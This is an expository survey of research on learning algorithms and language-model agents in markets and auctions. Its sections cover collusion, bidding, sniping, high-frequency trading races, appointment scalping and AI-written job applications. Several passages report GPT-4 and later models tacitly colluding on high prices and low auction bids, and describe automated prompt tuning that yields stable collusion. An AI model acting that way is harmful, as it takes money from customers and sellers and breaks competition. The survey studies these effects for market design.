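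People also collude in laboratory markets, but mostly in small ones. In experiments where firms chose how much to produce, Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler found some collusion between two firms and hardly any among four or more. The programs' prices stayed high when the number of sellers changed. Tobias Werner compared the two more directly by putting people and Q-learning programs in the same market. With two sellers, prices stayed level or rose as programs replaced people. With three, competition weakened if most of the sellers were programs and the people were inexperienced. An authority that relies on a third or fourth seller to keep prices competitive may therefore be relying on people's difficulty colluding in larger groups.

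Critics have questioned whether such high prices reflect strategy. A program might keep its price high because it expects punishment for a cut, or because it has never learned that a cut would be profitable. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes showed that prices depend heavily on the learning rule. Their programs competed prices down to cost when they also updated their estimates for prices they had not charged. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied in *Algorithmic Collusion* that the disputed programs explored prices mechanically, and that programs which explore at random learn genuine collusion. The punishments in their own market support this reply, since a program that had merely failed to learn would have no reason to respond to a price cut and then return to the old price.

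Customers pay the same whether a program has failed to learn or is acting strategically, but the remedies differ. Better information should help a program that has failed to learn, though it could also help a strategic program monitor its rivals more closely.

### Low bids in first-price auctions

Banchio and Skrzypacz studied Q-learning programs that could not have learned to punish each other, because their only record of past auctions was their own estimates of what each bid would earn. Two programs each valued an item at 1 and could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The researchers ran each auction format 1,000 times, with a million auctions per run. In second-price auctions, both programs ended up bidding 0.95, as theory predicts. In first-price auctions, the average price was 0.24, with wide variation between runs.

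A program whose rival kept making the same bid would learn to outbid it by one step, so the low bids did not come from an inability to find a better bid. Suppose both bidders are at 0.30, and each estimates the long-run value of that bid at 35. One happens to try 0.35, wins every time and switches. The other keeps losing, so its estimate for 0.30 falls, and it tries different bids until it also settles on 0.35. Each now wins half the auctions and earns 0.325 on average, which is worth only 32.5 in the long run. But the first bidder's estimate for 0.30 is still near 35, because it hasn't made that bid since switching. It goes back to 0.30, and if the other bidder also lowers its bid at about the same time, the low bids resume. When Banchio and Skrzypacz let the programs go on experimenting for 100 million auctions, the bids kept moving among several low levels.

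In a second-price auction, the winner pays the rival's bid, so if the rival bids 0.30, a bid of 0.95 earns the same profit as a bid of 0.35. The winner has no incentive to lower its bid to just above the rival's, and both bids drift to the top of the range.

Banchio and Skrzypacz tested three other explanations for why bidding was collusive in first-price auctions but competitive in second-price ones. One was that second-price auctions have a dominant strategy. They charged winners a blend of the two bids, which removes the dominant strategy, but blends close to the second price still produced competitive bidding. Another was that random experiments find fewer profitable bids in a first-price auction, but allowing the programs to try only neighbouring bids made little difference. The third was that programs in second-price auctions never happened to reach collusive bids, but programs started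 at low bids moved away from them. The second-price auction became collusive only when the researchers added an artificial pull towards low bids. Its high revenue therefore came less from strategy-proofness than from the fact that a winner pays nothing extra for bidding too much.

The theory of repeated games would not have predicted this, because it suggests that taking turns to win is easier to sustain in a second-price auction. In that format, the bidder whose turn it is can deter the other by bidding almost full value, at no cost. Programs that kept a record of who won last time might learn to take turns.

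In the simulations, first-price bids rose almost to the competitive level when programs were told the lowest bid that would have won. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its display-advertising auctions from second-price to first-price. A program can use it to update its estimates for every bid after each auction. For example, a bidder at 0.35 facing a rival at 0.35 learns that 0.30 would have earned nothing, so it gradually lowers its high estimate for 0.30. Like the definition of regret, this calculation holds the rival's bid fixed. It therefore benefits the auctioneer by leaving out the possibility that both bidders could return to 0.30 together.

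Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that the same information could backfire if bidders switched to programs that remember recent bids and use them to coordinate. Adding bidders may also help. With three programs, low bids were harder to sustain unless the programs put even more weight on future payoffs (γ = 0.999).

The contrast between first-price and second-price auctions may not be general. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (2023) reports that the format hardly affected revenue when Q-learning bidders had constant values. The number of bidders mattered much more, with an effect of about 11 percent of average revenue. Second-price auctions earned more when bidders used contextual bandits, which learn the best bid for each situation, while first-price auctions earned more when bidders used pacing programs, which scale bids to make a budget last. An organiser who chooses a format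 by simulation therefore needs to simulate the software that bidders use, and to check again when they change it.

### Language models that set prices

Q-learning needs long and costly training to set prices, and competitors can exploit it. Fish and colleagues asked whether language models, which have both problems to a lesser extent, would also arrive at high prices. They chose GPT-4 because it was the only one of five models that reliably found the most profitable price when acting as a monopolist.

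Two agents each set a price in 300 periods. Each could read up to 100 periods of both sellers' prices, along with its own sales and profits, and wrote down plans and insights to use in the next period. The researchers did not tell the agents how demand worked or that their rival was a program. Every agent's top priority was to maximise long-run profit, but the researchers varied the advice that followed. One prompt, here called the profit prompt, told the agent not to take actions "which undermine profitability". The other, the sales prompt, encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that charging less than the competitor usually leads to more sales.

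Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level in the final 50 periods, across 21 runs per prompt. Under the sales prompt, the average price was 1.69 and the average profit was 28.6, compared with 22.3 under competition. Under the profit prompt, prices were higher, sometimes above 1.92, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The sales prompt had not taught the agents anything new about demand, since agents with either prompt said yes 20 times out of 20 when asked whether undercutting usually sells more.

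Fish and colleagues looked for the cause in the agents' written plans. Agents given the profit prompt wrote more often that they wanted to avoid price wars. To test whether such sentences affected prices, the researchers reset the runs to an early period, replaced the agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose its price again. The price rose by about 0.04 on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. The method also erased the agent's insights, which could have affected the price, but that can't explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

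There is less evidence that the agents punished each other. When a rival cut its price by 0.10, agents with the profit prompt cut theirs by only about 0.01 in the next period, and agents with the sales prompt by 0.002. Responses this small would not make undercutting unprofitable, although a large cut might provoke a stronger response. When an agent with the profit prompt faced one with the sales prompt, the agent with the sales prompt charged less and earned more. High prices in these markets seem to depend partly on agents not cutting prices in order to avoid a price war that might not happen.

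Fish and colleagues cite a related study by Han, Huffman and Liu, in which managers with strong cognitive skills favoured keeping prices high, while less skilled managers overestimated the profit from undercutting and got into more price wars. But people and models responded differently to impatience. In a laboratory experiment by Feinberg and Husted, people colluded less when future profits counted for less. Telling GPT-4 that earlier profit is always preferable left its average price at 1.69, and its plans mentioned price wars more often.

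The newest results suggest that better models still collude. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the profit prompt and GPT-5.2, a reasoning model. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2, a little under halfway from the competitive to the monopoly level. GPT-5.2 colluded less successfully than GPT-4, which earned more with either prompt, but it still charged well above the competitive price. A 2025 follow-up found the same tendency, to varying degrees, in Claude and Gemini models.

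Fish and colleagues wrote their prompts by hand, but *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) automated the search for one. Two agents shared a prompt that at first contained no extra instruction. The researchers repeatedly ran the agents in several simulated markets and revised the prompt, and the revised prompt led to stable collusion. A company that tunes its pricing agent automatically could end up with a prompt that leads to collusion even if nobody asked for high prices. Reading the prompt may not reveal the problem, since the sentences in Fish and colleagues' profit prompt look harmless.

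Language models can also keep bids low in auctions. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly in a first-price auction for an item worth the same to both. When the agents were told in the prompt that lower bids mean lower payments, each earned 11.5 percent of the item's value per auction on average, which implies a price of about 77 percent of the value. When they were told instead that higher bids win more often, the price was about 99 percent. After every auction, the agents learned the lowest bid that would have won. The same information made Q-learning bidders competitive, but an auctioneer can't count on it to stop language-model agents from holding bids down.

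### Sellers that exploit a learning buyer

Sellers can also learn from bidders, and many use past bids to set reserve prices. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2020) describes how buyers can manipulate this process to get lower reserves. A buyer who bids full value now may lead the seller to set a higher reserve later. Even a second-price auction can then give bidders a reason to hide their values, because bidding full value is guaranteed to be the best strategy only in a single auction with a fixed reserve.

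A seller can do more damage by manipulating a buyer that learns by a known rule. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2018), Mark Braverman, Jieming Mao, Jon Schneider and Matthew Weinberg studied a seller who offers the same buyer one item per round. The buyer's value changes at random each round, and the seller never sees it. The buyer uses one of several standard regret-minimising rules that almost always choose the action with the best total payoff so far. Braverman and colleagues proved that the seller can take nearly all of the buyer's gains.

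In a simplified example, the item is worth $1 to the buyer in half of the rounds and $2 in the other half. The buyer chooses whether to accept before learning the price. It keeps a separate total of its gains and losses from accepting at each value, and accepts as long as accepting has paid off so far at the current value.

| Phase | Price | Rounds | Buyer's total in $1 rounds at the end | Buyer's total in $2 rounds at the end | Seller's revenue |
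|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Free | 2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 | $0 |
| 2 | $2 | 2,000 | $0 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| 3 | $22 | 200 | $0 (declines) | $0 | $2,200 |

The seller collects $6,200 out of a possible $6,300. The best constant price, whether $1 or $2, would have brought in $4,200. The buyer gains nothing, yet its regret is zero, because neither always accepting nor always declining would have done better at either value. Low regret only means that no fixed choice would have beaten the buyer's actual choices at the prices it faced, so it doesn't protect the buyer from a seller who sets those prices based on the buyer's learning rule.

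Braverman and colleagues' construction is more complicated, but it also offers good terms first and bad terms later. They found two defences. The first is never to bid above value, which keeps the buyer from losing everything, though it can still lose more than it would to a constant price. The second is a regret-minimising rule they designed, against which the seller can do no better than charge the best constant price. An agent's learning rule may therefore matter as much to its principal as how well it bids in a single auction.

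Free trials that turn into expensive subscriptions exploit a similar weakness in people. A person who sees a price of $22 for something worth $2 can refuse at once, no matter how good the earlier deals were. A language-model agent that reads each price before accepting could do the same. The theorem applies to rules that evaluate an offer only by its past payoffs.

### Rules trained on adapting participants

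An organiser can use the same knowledge of learners to help them. In *The Good Shepherd*, Balaguer, Köster and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) trained a mechanism on how its participants adapt. Four participants each received some money and decided how much to put into a common pool. The pool grew by 60 percent, and the mechanism divided it.

If the mechanism divides the pool equally, a participant who puts in $1 gets back only 40 cents of the resulting $1.60, so everyone is tempted to contribute nothing. If it divides the pool in proportion to contributions, each participant gets back $1.60 for every $1 they put in, so contributing everything is a dominant strategy.

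Balaguer and colleagues trained their mechanism in two nested loops. In the inner loop, simulated participants started with random contributions and adjusted them over ten rounds to earn more. In the outer loop, the program changed the division rule to raise the participants' total earnings over all ten rounds, then restarted with new participants. The trained rule did better than equal, random and proportional division. Its advantage over the proportional rule must have come from getting the simulated participants to contribute sooner, not from giving them a better final strategy, because full contribution already produces the largest possible total.

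The researchers then tested the rule on 236 groups of four people, who played for real money, and it again did better than the alternatives. Dropouts weaken this evidence. Random choices replaced those of people who left, and although the researchers excluded these from the analysis (39 percent of all responses), the remaining players had still reacted to them. The experiment still shows that a rule trained on simple simulated learners can work on people. However, a rule that is best once everyone has learned to play may not be best for people who use it only ten times.

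### Whether agents learn fast enough

Few markets last as long as these simulations. 100,000 rounds would take 274 years at one price change a day, or ten weeks at one a minute, and even in ten weeks costs, customers and rivals would probably change. Advertising auctions offer enough rounds, but programs also need more rounds under realistic conditions. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) ran learning programs for 500,000 auctions when each bidder's value stayed the same, and for 10 million when values varied, because each value came up less often.

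Language models need far fewer rounds in some tasks. In Fish and colleagues' first three runs, GPT-4 set prices as a monopolist and found a nearly optimal price within 100 periods each time. Its notes to itself were important, since in a later test all 12 runs with notes found the right price, but only 6 of 12 did when the researchers erased the notes after every period.

In auctions, however, GPT-4o did not improve over the 15 rounds in Shah and colleagues' study. In first-price auctions, its average error was 25.2 percent of the average theoretical bid in both the first five rounds and the last five. In second-price auctions, the error rose from 12.8 to 14.5 percent, which could be due to chance. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2024 study for the broader claim that language-model agents rarely learn from repeated auctions, but that study appears to be an early version of Shah and colleagues'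 work, so it adds little independent support.

Feedback may explain the difference between the two tasks. A monopolist sees a new profit figure after every price change, but a wrong bid in a second-price auction usually has no effect on profit. Suppose a bidder with a value of $30 bids $27 against two rivals who bid their true values, which are spread evenly between $0 and $49. The error costs money only if the higher rival bid falls between $27 and $30, which happens in about 7 percent of auctions. Shah and colleagues also warned the agents not to assume that patterns would repeat, and gave them a history of results but no notes of their own to build on.

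People get the same poor feedback and don't reliably learn the right lesson from it either. Their bids often change in the first few rounds, so some experiments exclude those rounds from their results. But the Berlin students went from underbidding to overbidding in ordinary sealed auctions. Someone who overbids and still profits has no obvious reason to stop.

Language-model pricing agents, by contrast, reached high prices within 300 periods. They did not have to learn through play that price wars are costly, because people have written about it at length. A new agent's prices could therefore be too high from the start, so waiting for signs of learning would be a poor way to detect collusion.

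## Acting at any moment and at machine speed

The programs that first disrupted online auctions followed simple instructions and checked the bids far more often than a person would. They didn't learn from play or reason about their rivals. In 2002 the search company Overture sold the places beside its search results in a first-price auction that never closed. Advertisers paid their own bid for every click and could change it at any time. Li's account of the sawtooth in advertisers' bids refers to auctions of this kind. Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007), in *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, studied the pattern in a year of bids from 1,000 of Overture's top markets, each for a single search term.

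### Bids that climb and collapse

Many advertisers apparently left their bidding to an autobidder, a program Overture supplied. It raised the bid one cent at a time to reach the highest place available within the advertiser's maximum, and lowered the bid whenever it could without losing a place.

Suppose a click is worth 60 cents to one advertiser and 80 cents to another, and the minimum bid is 5 cents. The 60-cent advertiser starts in second place with a bid of 5 cents, and the 80-cent advertiser is on top with 6. The 60-cent advertiser's autobidder bids 7 cents, the other's answers with 8, and after 54 such raises the 80-cent advertiser is bidding 60. Its rival can't go higher without paying more than a click is worth to it, so it drops back to 5 cents, which buys the same second place for less. The 80-cent advertiser then needs only 6 cents to stay on top, and the raises start again.

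A more intelligent program would have stopped competing for the top place once the price passed about 17 cents a click. Edelman and Ostrovsky cite industry data in which the second advertisement on a page gets about 78 percent as many clicks as the first. For every 100 clicks available in the top place, the 60-cent advertiser can therefore earn about $43 by staying in second place at 5 cents a click, and it would earn less than that in the top place at any price above about 17 cents. The autobidder kept raising its bid until it reached 60 cents because it was instructed to get the highest place it could afford. People could have made the same bids, but few would make 54 one-cent raises and then start again.

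The cycle is inefficient because the advertiser who values the top place most holds it only about half the time. It can also reduce the search engine's revenue. If there were only one place to sell, the price would average 32.5 cents as it climbed from 5 to 60, while a second-price auction with honest bids would bring in 60 cents.

The losses in Overture's records are less clear-cut. Edelman and Ostrovsky estimated what the company would have earned from a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which charges each advertiser for the value the others lose because it takes part, and makes honest bidding the best strategy whatever the others bid. Revenue would have been about 7 percent higher for search terms with at least ten bidders, but would have averaged about a third lower across all terms. Both estimates probably understate what the auction would have earned, because they treat an advertiser's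 highest bid in a week as the true value of a click. Still, the evidence that cycling cost Overture money is limited to the search terms with the most bidders.

Search engines later moved to a rule under which each advertiser pays the next-highest bid. In the example, the 80-cent advertiser can bid 80 cents and pay 60, and the 60-cent advertiser pays the 5-cent minimum for second place. Neither can pay less for the same place by lowering its bid, so the sudden drop that restarts the cycle is no longer profitable. The same feature kept bids high among the learning programs in second-price auctions.

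But advertisers can still have reason to change their bids under this rule. With 100 clicks in the top place, the 80-cent advertiser earns $20 there at a price of 60 cents a click. In second place it would get 78 clicks at 5 cents each and earn about $58, so it does better by bidding less than its rival. If it bids 59 cents, the rival takes the top place at 59 cents a click, earns $1 and wants second place too.

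Rankings from 2005 suggest that some advertisers kept responding to each other. Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top advertiser for ten search terms on Google and Yahoo about every seven minutes for 12 days, when both companies used rules based on the next-highest bid. The median spell at the top lasted 14 minutes. On Yahoo, two websites competing for "mesothelioma", a cancer linked to asbestos, changed places 14 times in under three hours, while one company held the top place for "car rent" throughout the 12 days. On Google, one website advertising for "arthritis" regained the top place within about seven minutes whenever its rival took it, but the rival sometimes took many hours to respond. The likely explanation is that a fast program was competing with a slow one or with a person, though Edelman and Ostrovsky could not rule out a technical cause because they could not see the bids.

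Limiting advertisers to a few bid changes a day would also slow the cycle, but Edelman and Ostrovsky doubted that it would end strategic bidding. It would also stop advertisers from responding quickly when the value of a click changed, and it might help them collude.

### The last seconds of an online auction

An eBay auction ends at a fixed time. Each bidder enters a maximum, and the site raises the price just enough to keep the highest maximum in the lead, usually to $1 above the second-highest. Since the winner's own maximum doesn't set the price, a bidder could enter the item's full value at any point and leave. Many instead bid in the last moments, which is called sniping.

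Sniping saves money against rivals who haven't entered their full value. Suppose a lamp is worth $50 to one bidder and $40 to another, and the second has entered a maximum of only $25, intending to raise it if necessary. If the first bidder enters $50 on the first day, the rival has time to go up to $40, and the lamp sells for $41. If the same bid arrives seconds before the close, the rival can't respond, and the lamp sells for $26. If the rival had entered $40 at the start, the snipe would have saved no money, and the rival would have lost nothing by being away.

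Amazon's early auctions instead extended the deadline when a bid came near the end, so the $40 bidder would still have had time to answer. Alvin Roth and Axel Ockenfels compared the two sites and found much less sniping on Amazon, where bids arrived throughout the auction.

Once a bidder has chosen a maximum, a simple timer can snipe, and commercial services have long offered to do it. Constant attention matters mainly for the bidder being sniped. If the $40 bidder had an agent that watched the auction to the end, a sniper would have to bid too late for the agent to reply, which would mean fractions of a second before the close rather than minutes. An agent that enters its principal's full value on the first day avoids this contest over timing, and protects its principal better than an agent that replies quickly but starts with a low maximum.

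Shah and colleagues tested whether language models respond to the closing rule as people do. Three GPT-4o agents bid for an item that each valued privately at between $0 and $99. They had ten turns, which the prompt called days, and on each they could raise their maximum bid or hold. On the first nine days they moved in random order and saw the earlier moves. On the tenth they moved at the same time, to imitate a last-second bid that nobody can answer. In half the auctions, the bidding continued for another day whenever a last-day bid put a new bidder in the lead.

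With a fixed close, the winner last raised its maximum on the final scheduled day in 19 of 30 auctions (63 percent). With the extension rule, it did so in only 2 of 30 (7 percent), and the median day of the winner's last raise moved from day ten to between days five and six. The prompts contained no advice on strategy, so the agents followed the human pattern without being told to.

The measure doesn't separate an agent that waited from one that raised its maximum a little every day, because both would make their last raise on day ten. The difference in bidding between the two closing rules is stronger evidence of waiting. GPT-4o could have worked out the advantage of waiting or remembered it from the many descriptions of eBay sniping. Speed played no part in either case, because every agent had as long as it needed for each turn. On a real site, a language-model agent that began to think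 five seconds before the close might miss it, while a simple bidding timer would not.

### A race to an outdated price

During the trading day, most stock exchanges process each order the instant it arrives rather than at a set closing time, so a tiny head start can decide who trades. Budish, Cramton and Shim argued in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) that this rule creates a race for speed even when nobody has private information.

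Suppose a trading firm offers to buy a share at $9.99 and to sell it at $10.01. The firm earns the two-cent gap, called the spread, for standing ready to trade. The price of a closely related fund then jumps, and every firm's computers can calculate that the share is now worth $10.05. The first firm sends a message to cancel its outdated offer to sell at $10.01 while other firms send orders to buy at that price, and the exchange processes the messages in the order they arrive.

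If the firm and four equally fast rivals take part, it has a one in five chance of cancelling in time. Otherwise it loses 4 cents a share, so its average loss is 3.2 cents a share. To cover these losses it has to quote a wider spread, and ordinary investors pay for that, including those who have never tried to trade quickly.

A faster connection helps a firm until its rivals buy one too. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm has to invest or lose to those that do, but once all of them have invested, none has gained an advantage over the others. Opportunities to profit from speed also persist, because although the prices of related assets move together over minutes, one always moves before the other over millionths of a second.

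Ordinary trading records don't show these races because they leave out failed attempts to trade or cancel. In a 2022 paper, Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill used London Stock Exchange messages that included those attempts, and found about one race a minute for each stock in the FTSE 100 index. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and accounted for about a fifth of all trading. The researchers estimated the cost at roughly 0.005% of the value traded, or 50 cents on a $10,000 trade, which adds up to a large sum across a whole market.

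Language models are far too slow to take part in these races. If a model needed one second to read a price and write an order, 100,000 races of ten microseconds each could take place in that time. The programs that win make very simple decisions and run on specialised equipment. A language model could help to write such a program or choose when to run it, but using one to decide each order would make a trading firm slower than it was in 2015.

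### Trading in batches

Budish and colleagues proposed that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then trade them all at once at a single price. An order that arrives early in the interval has no advantage over one that arrives late.

In the example, the firm with the outdated offer would usually have time to cancel it before the next auction. Rivals whose messages travel 100 microseconds faster would benefit only if the news broke in the last 100 microseconds of the interval, or the last thousandth of it. Even then, they would have to outbid each other for the shares, so the price would rise towards $10.05 and the firm would lose much less than 4 cents.

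The drawback of this remedy is that no trade can take place between auctions, so no new price can form. Aldridge argues that periodic auctions "prevent timely price discovery", and supports this with theory, a natural experiment and a regulator's review. The theory comes from Songzi Du and Haoxiang Zhu, who calculated how often a market should hold auctions. If news arrives on a schedule, the auctions should match it. But most news arrives at random, and auctions should then be much more frequent than the news so that traders can respond soon after it breaks.

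The natural experiment took place in Taiwan, where the stock exchange used auctions for years and cut the interval between them from 25 seconds to 5 between 2010 and 2014. One study found that the change made the market work better overall, though measures of how accurately prices reflected information were mixed. When the exchange switched to continuous trading in 2020, small and medium-sized companies' shares became easier to trade and their prices more accurate, while the accuracy of large companies' prices hardly changed. The gains went mostly to faster traders, and individual investors in smaller companies lost more than before.

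This is good evidence against holding auctions every five seconds, but Budish and colleagues had proposed holding them every tenth of a second. In Aldridge's model, batch auctions do worse than continuous trading partly because urgent traders wait half an interval on average. With auctions every tenth of a second, that wait would be 50 milliseconds, too short for a person to notice.

The regulatory evidence is also limited. The European Securities and Markets Authority reviewed periodic auctions that ran alongside continuous markets, and found that 99.9 percent of the orders in them were tied to prices set elsewhere. Because those auctions took their prices from the continuous markets, we can't learn from them how well auctions would set prices if there were no continuous market.

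Short batches would do little to help slow agents react to news in time. If a language model took a second to react, ten auctions would pass and the price would move before it could trade. An interval long enough to let it compete equally with specialised programs would be close to the delays that Taiwan abandoned. Slow participants would still pay less to trade if short batches narrowed spreads, as they do in Budish and colleagues' model.

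The American exchange IEX chose a different way to slow the race, delaying all incoming orders by 350 microseconds.

### Free appointments and the programs that take them

Appointments at a public office have no market price to discover, so waiting a day to allocate them does much less harm than delaying trades on a stock market. Yet many offices post open slots on a website and give each one to the first person who clicks on it.

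*How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) describes how scalpers make money from this rule. Their software watches the website and books new slots under fake names as soon as they appear. When a customer pays, the scalper cancels the booking and instantly rebooks the slot in the customer's name. An identity check at the appointment doesn't catch this, because the booking is by then in the customer's real name. Slots that the scalper can't sell may go unused, even when the office is fully booked.

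Scalpers at prestigious Chinese hospitals resold places in the queue for up to 50 times the original price. After the war in Syria increased demand for German visas, scalpers charged up to $500 for a consulate appointment. The German Foreign Office tried adding slots, delaying the return of cancelled ones and giving some out by email, but scalpers remained active. Releasing slots at secret times doesn't help either, because a scalper's program checks for them constantly and people don't. A secret closing time can, however, discourage sniping in an auction.

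Hakimov and colleagues proposed collecting applications for a set period, such as a day, and holding a lottery if there are more applications than slots. Cancelled slots go into the next day's lottery. If 30 people apply for 10 slots, each has a one-in-three chance. A scalper who enters a customer's real name can offer only that same chance, so the customer has no reason to pay. A scalper who added 970 invented names would win nearly all the slots but couldn't pass them on to customers, because any slot the scalper cancelled would go into another lottery, which the customer would probably lose.

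To stop scalping, a booking system has to remove both the advantage of speed and the chance to transfer a slot. If the system only required customers' real names, people who expected to get nothing by themselves would still hire a fast scalper to book for them. If it assigned slots by lottery but didn't require names, a scalper could flood the lottery with entries and sell any slots it won.

The researchers tested both systems in a laboratory, where participants decided whether to enter the market as scalpers. Under the first-come-first-served rule, scalpers made steady profits when there were many more applicants than slots. Under the lottery, fewer than 20 percent of the scalpers were still entering in the final round. The American Economic Association's *Black market for appointments* (2021) reports that they lost money on average under the lottery, whether demand was high or low. Applicants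 were better off with the lottery at both levels of demand.

The applicants also departed from the theory by often refusing to buy from a scalper, even when the price was below what the slot was worth to them and they had no other way to get one. Hakimov and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to discourage scalpers from charging high prices or coming back. An agent instructed to get its principal an appointment at any price up to a limit would probably pay, which would make scalping more profitable under the old rule, whereas the lottery doesn't depend on anyone refusing to buy.

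Scalping software needs no more intelligence than an autobidder, since it only checks a page, fills in a form and repeats. A language-model agent that rereads the page each time and decides where to click would probably be slower than a script written for that website, so giving every applicant such an agent wouldn't make them as fast as the scalpers. But language models may let more people use scripts, since they can write one for somebody who can't program. If many applicants did this, the slots would go to the fastest script, and people without one would have even less chance than now. In the lottery, an application typed by hand at noon has the same chance as one that a script sent a millisecond after the system opened.

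The American Economic Association notes that a ticket lottery is unlikely to work for big concerts and sporting events, where checking everyone's identity at the door is too much trouble. Without those checks, a program can win by applying under thousands of names, even though speed gives it no advantage.

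## Rules that ration by effort

A lottery for appointments removes the advantage of fast booking software, but it doesn't discourage people who hardly need an appointment. Offices have usually relied on the trouble of applying, such as a long form, a journey or a morning in a waiting room, to keep away people who don't care enough to put up with it. Economists call these burdens ordeals.

### Who fills in the form

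Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, argued that an ordeal can direct a benefit to the people who gain most from it. Eyal and Herlitz repeat their simplest example, in which one person would gain 100 from a benefit and another only 10. An ordeal that imposes a burden equal to 11 keeps out the second person but not the first. Unlike a fee, this burden is pure waste, because nobody receives what the applicant gives up.

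A potential applicant applies if b > c, where b is the benefit to them and c is the burden of the effort. If success is uncertain, b is multiplied by the chance of success.

Suppose a clinic has 100 free places. In one group, 100 people each value a place at 100. In another, 200 people each value it at 30. Everyone rates the burden of filling in the form at 50, so only the first group applies, and everyone in it gets a place. If an agent reduces that burden to 1, all 300 people apply. If the clinic then draws lots, about two thirds of the places go to people who value them at 30, and the total value of the places falls from 10,000 to about 5,333.

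But the applicants' total effort on forms has fallen from 5,000 to 300. After subtracting that effort, the total value is 5,000 with the old form and 5,033 with agents, so the applicants as a group are no worse off even though selection has failed. An easier form would have been better than either. If it had required an effort of 31 per applicant, it would still have kept out the second group, and the net value would have been 6,900. The clinic loses that option when applicants use agents. If it had to serve everybody who applied, it would also now have to pay for 300 places instead of 100.

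The clinic could make the form 50 times longer, but the extra cost to applicants would mostly be money spent on computing power, so the form would in effect be an inefficient fee.

### When effort costs some people more

This calculation assumes that the form costs everyone the same. Suppose instead that 60 of the 100 people who value a place at 100 are so ill or overworked that the form would cost them 120. They don't apply, so 60 places stay empty and the net value is only 2,000. An agent that cuts everyone's cost to 1 raises the net value to 5,033. In this case, removing the ordeal improves targeting, because the form was excluding people in great need.

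The case for an ordeal depends on whether effort is harder for the intended recipients. *Strategic sorting* (2020), an analysis of ordeals in health care, argues that the patients most willing to bear them are those who benefit most. A field experiment in Indonesia partly supported this view. Making households apply for a welfare programme improved targeting, but moving the test centre further away reduced applications without improving targeting.

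Agents weaken some ordeals more than others. They can fill in forms and wait on the telephone, but they can't sit in a waiting room for a patient. Paperwork is probably hardest for people who are ill or read poorly, while people with well-paid work lose the most pay when they spend a morning waiting. If so, agents would mainly remove the ordeals that tend to screen out the people most in need.

### Letters as evidence of ability

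An employer who asks for a cover letter wants to know who would do the job best, as well as who wants it most. Effort can reveal who would do the job best only if better applicants find the task easier, a condition the economist Michael Spence set out in 1973.

Suppose an applicant gains 60 if the employer thinks they are strong rather than weak. Each point of letter quality costs a strong applicant 2 and a weak one 6. A ten-point letter would cost a weak applicant 60, so it isn't worth writing, but it costs a strong applicant only 20. The employer can therefore treat ten points as proof of strength. In general, if the gain is Δ and a point costs strong applicants κₕ and weak ones κₗ, a letter of quality q separates them when

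κₕ · q ≤ Δ ≤ κₗ · q

The shortest letter that works has quality Δ/κₗ, and writing it takes the strong applicant Δ · κₕ/κₗ in effort. That effort therefore depends on the ratio of κₕ to κₗ, not on how low the two are.

If AI cuts the cost per point to 1 for the strong applicant and 1.5 for the weak one, a convincing letter needs 40 points and costs the strong applicant 40, twice as much as before, even though each point costs half as much. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) shows that this extra effort can outweigh the savings from AI even when employers still identify every strong applicant. AI companies can also profit from helping weak applicants, because strong ones then have to buy more assistance to stand out. If letters can score at most 20 points, a perfect one would cost the weak applicant only 30, so employers could no longer tell weak applicants from strong ones.

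### Job applications before and after ChatGPT

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested whether written applications had worked as this kind of signal on Freelancer.com, where employers post short online jobs and applicants send a written proposal and a price. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications between January 2021 and July 2024. A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely they addressed the particular job. The researchers measured effort by the time between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

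In that earlier period, proposals that took longer to write scored higher, and the workers who wrote them were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Raising the score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. For jobs posted after late March 2024, the figure was about $15, and the score no longer predicted how well the worker would do the job. Proposals written with the site's own AI tool averaged 11.9, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written proposals, the ones that took longer scored lower. Scores across all proposals varied more than before, but employers could learn less from the differences.

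The average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 63 afterwards. Galdin and Silbert estimate from employers' clicks that employers considered about 12 applications per job before the release and 17 after. The later period was about three months shorter but had 46 percent more workers, who each sent 23 percent more applications on average. AI may have encouraged both increases, but a before-and-after comparison can't separate its effect from that of everything else that changed.

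*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) comes closer to isolating AI's effect. It studies the April 2023 launch of the site's writing tool, which only workers on certain paid plans could use. Workers with access sent more closely tailored letters than workers without it, and those who had tailored least before improved most. Across the market, the correlation between tailoring and getting an employer's reply fell by 52 percent. It also fell for letters written without the tool, so workers who wrote their own letters lost some of the benefit of tailoring them. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with replies rose by 22 percent. These market-wide changes are again before-and-after comparisons, and GPT-4, released only a month before the tool, may have contributed to them.

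Neither study could directly observe whether employers hired less able people as a result. Galdin and Silbert estimated this by modeling the market before ChatGPT, then simulating it with letters that gave employers no useful evidence. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Without informative letters, employers chose more by price, and able workers tended to have higher costs. Workers' visible records explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability, so they were little help.

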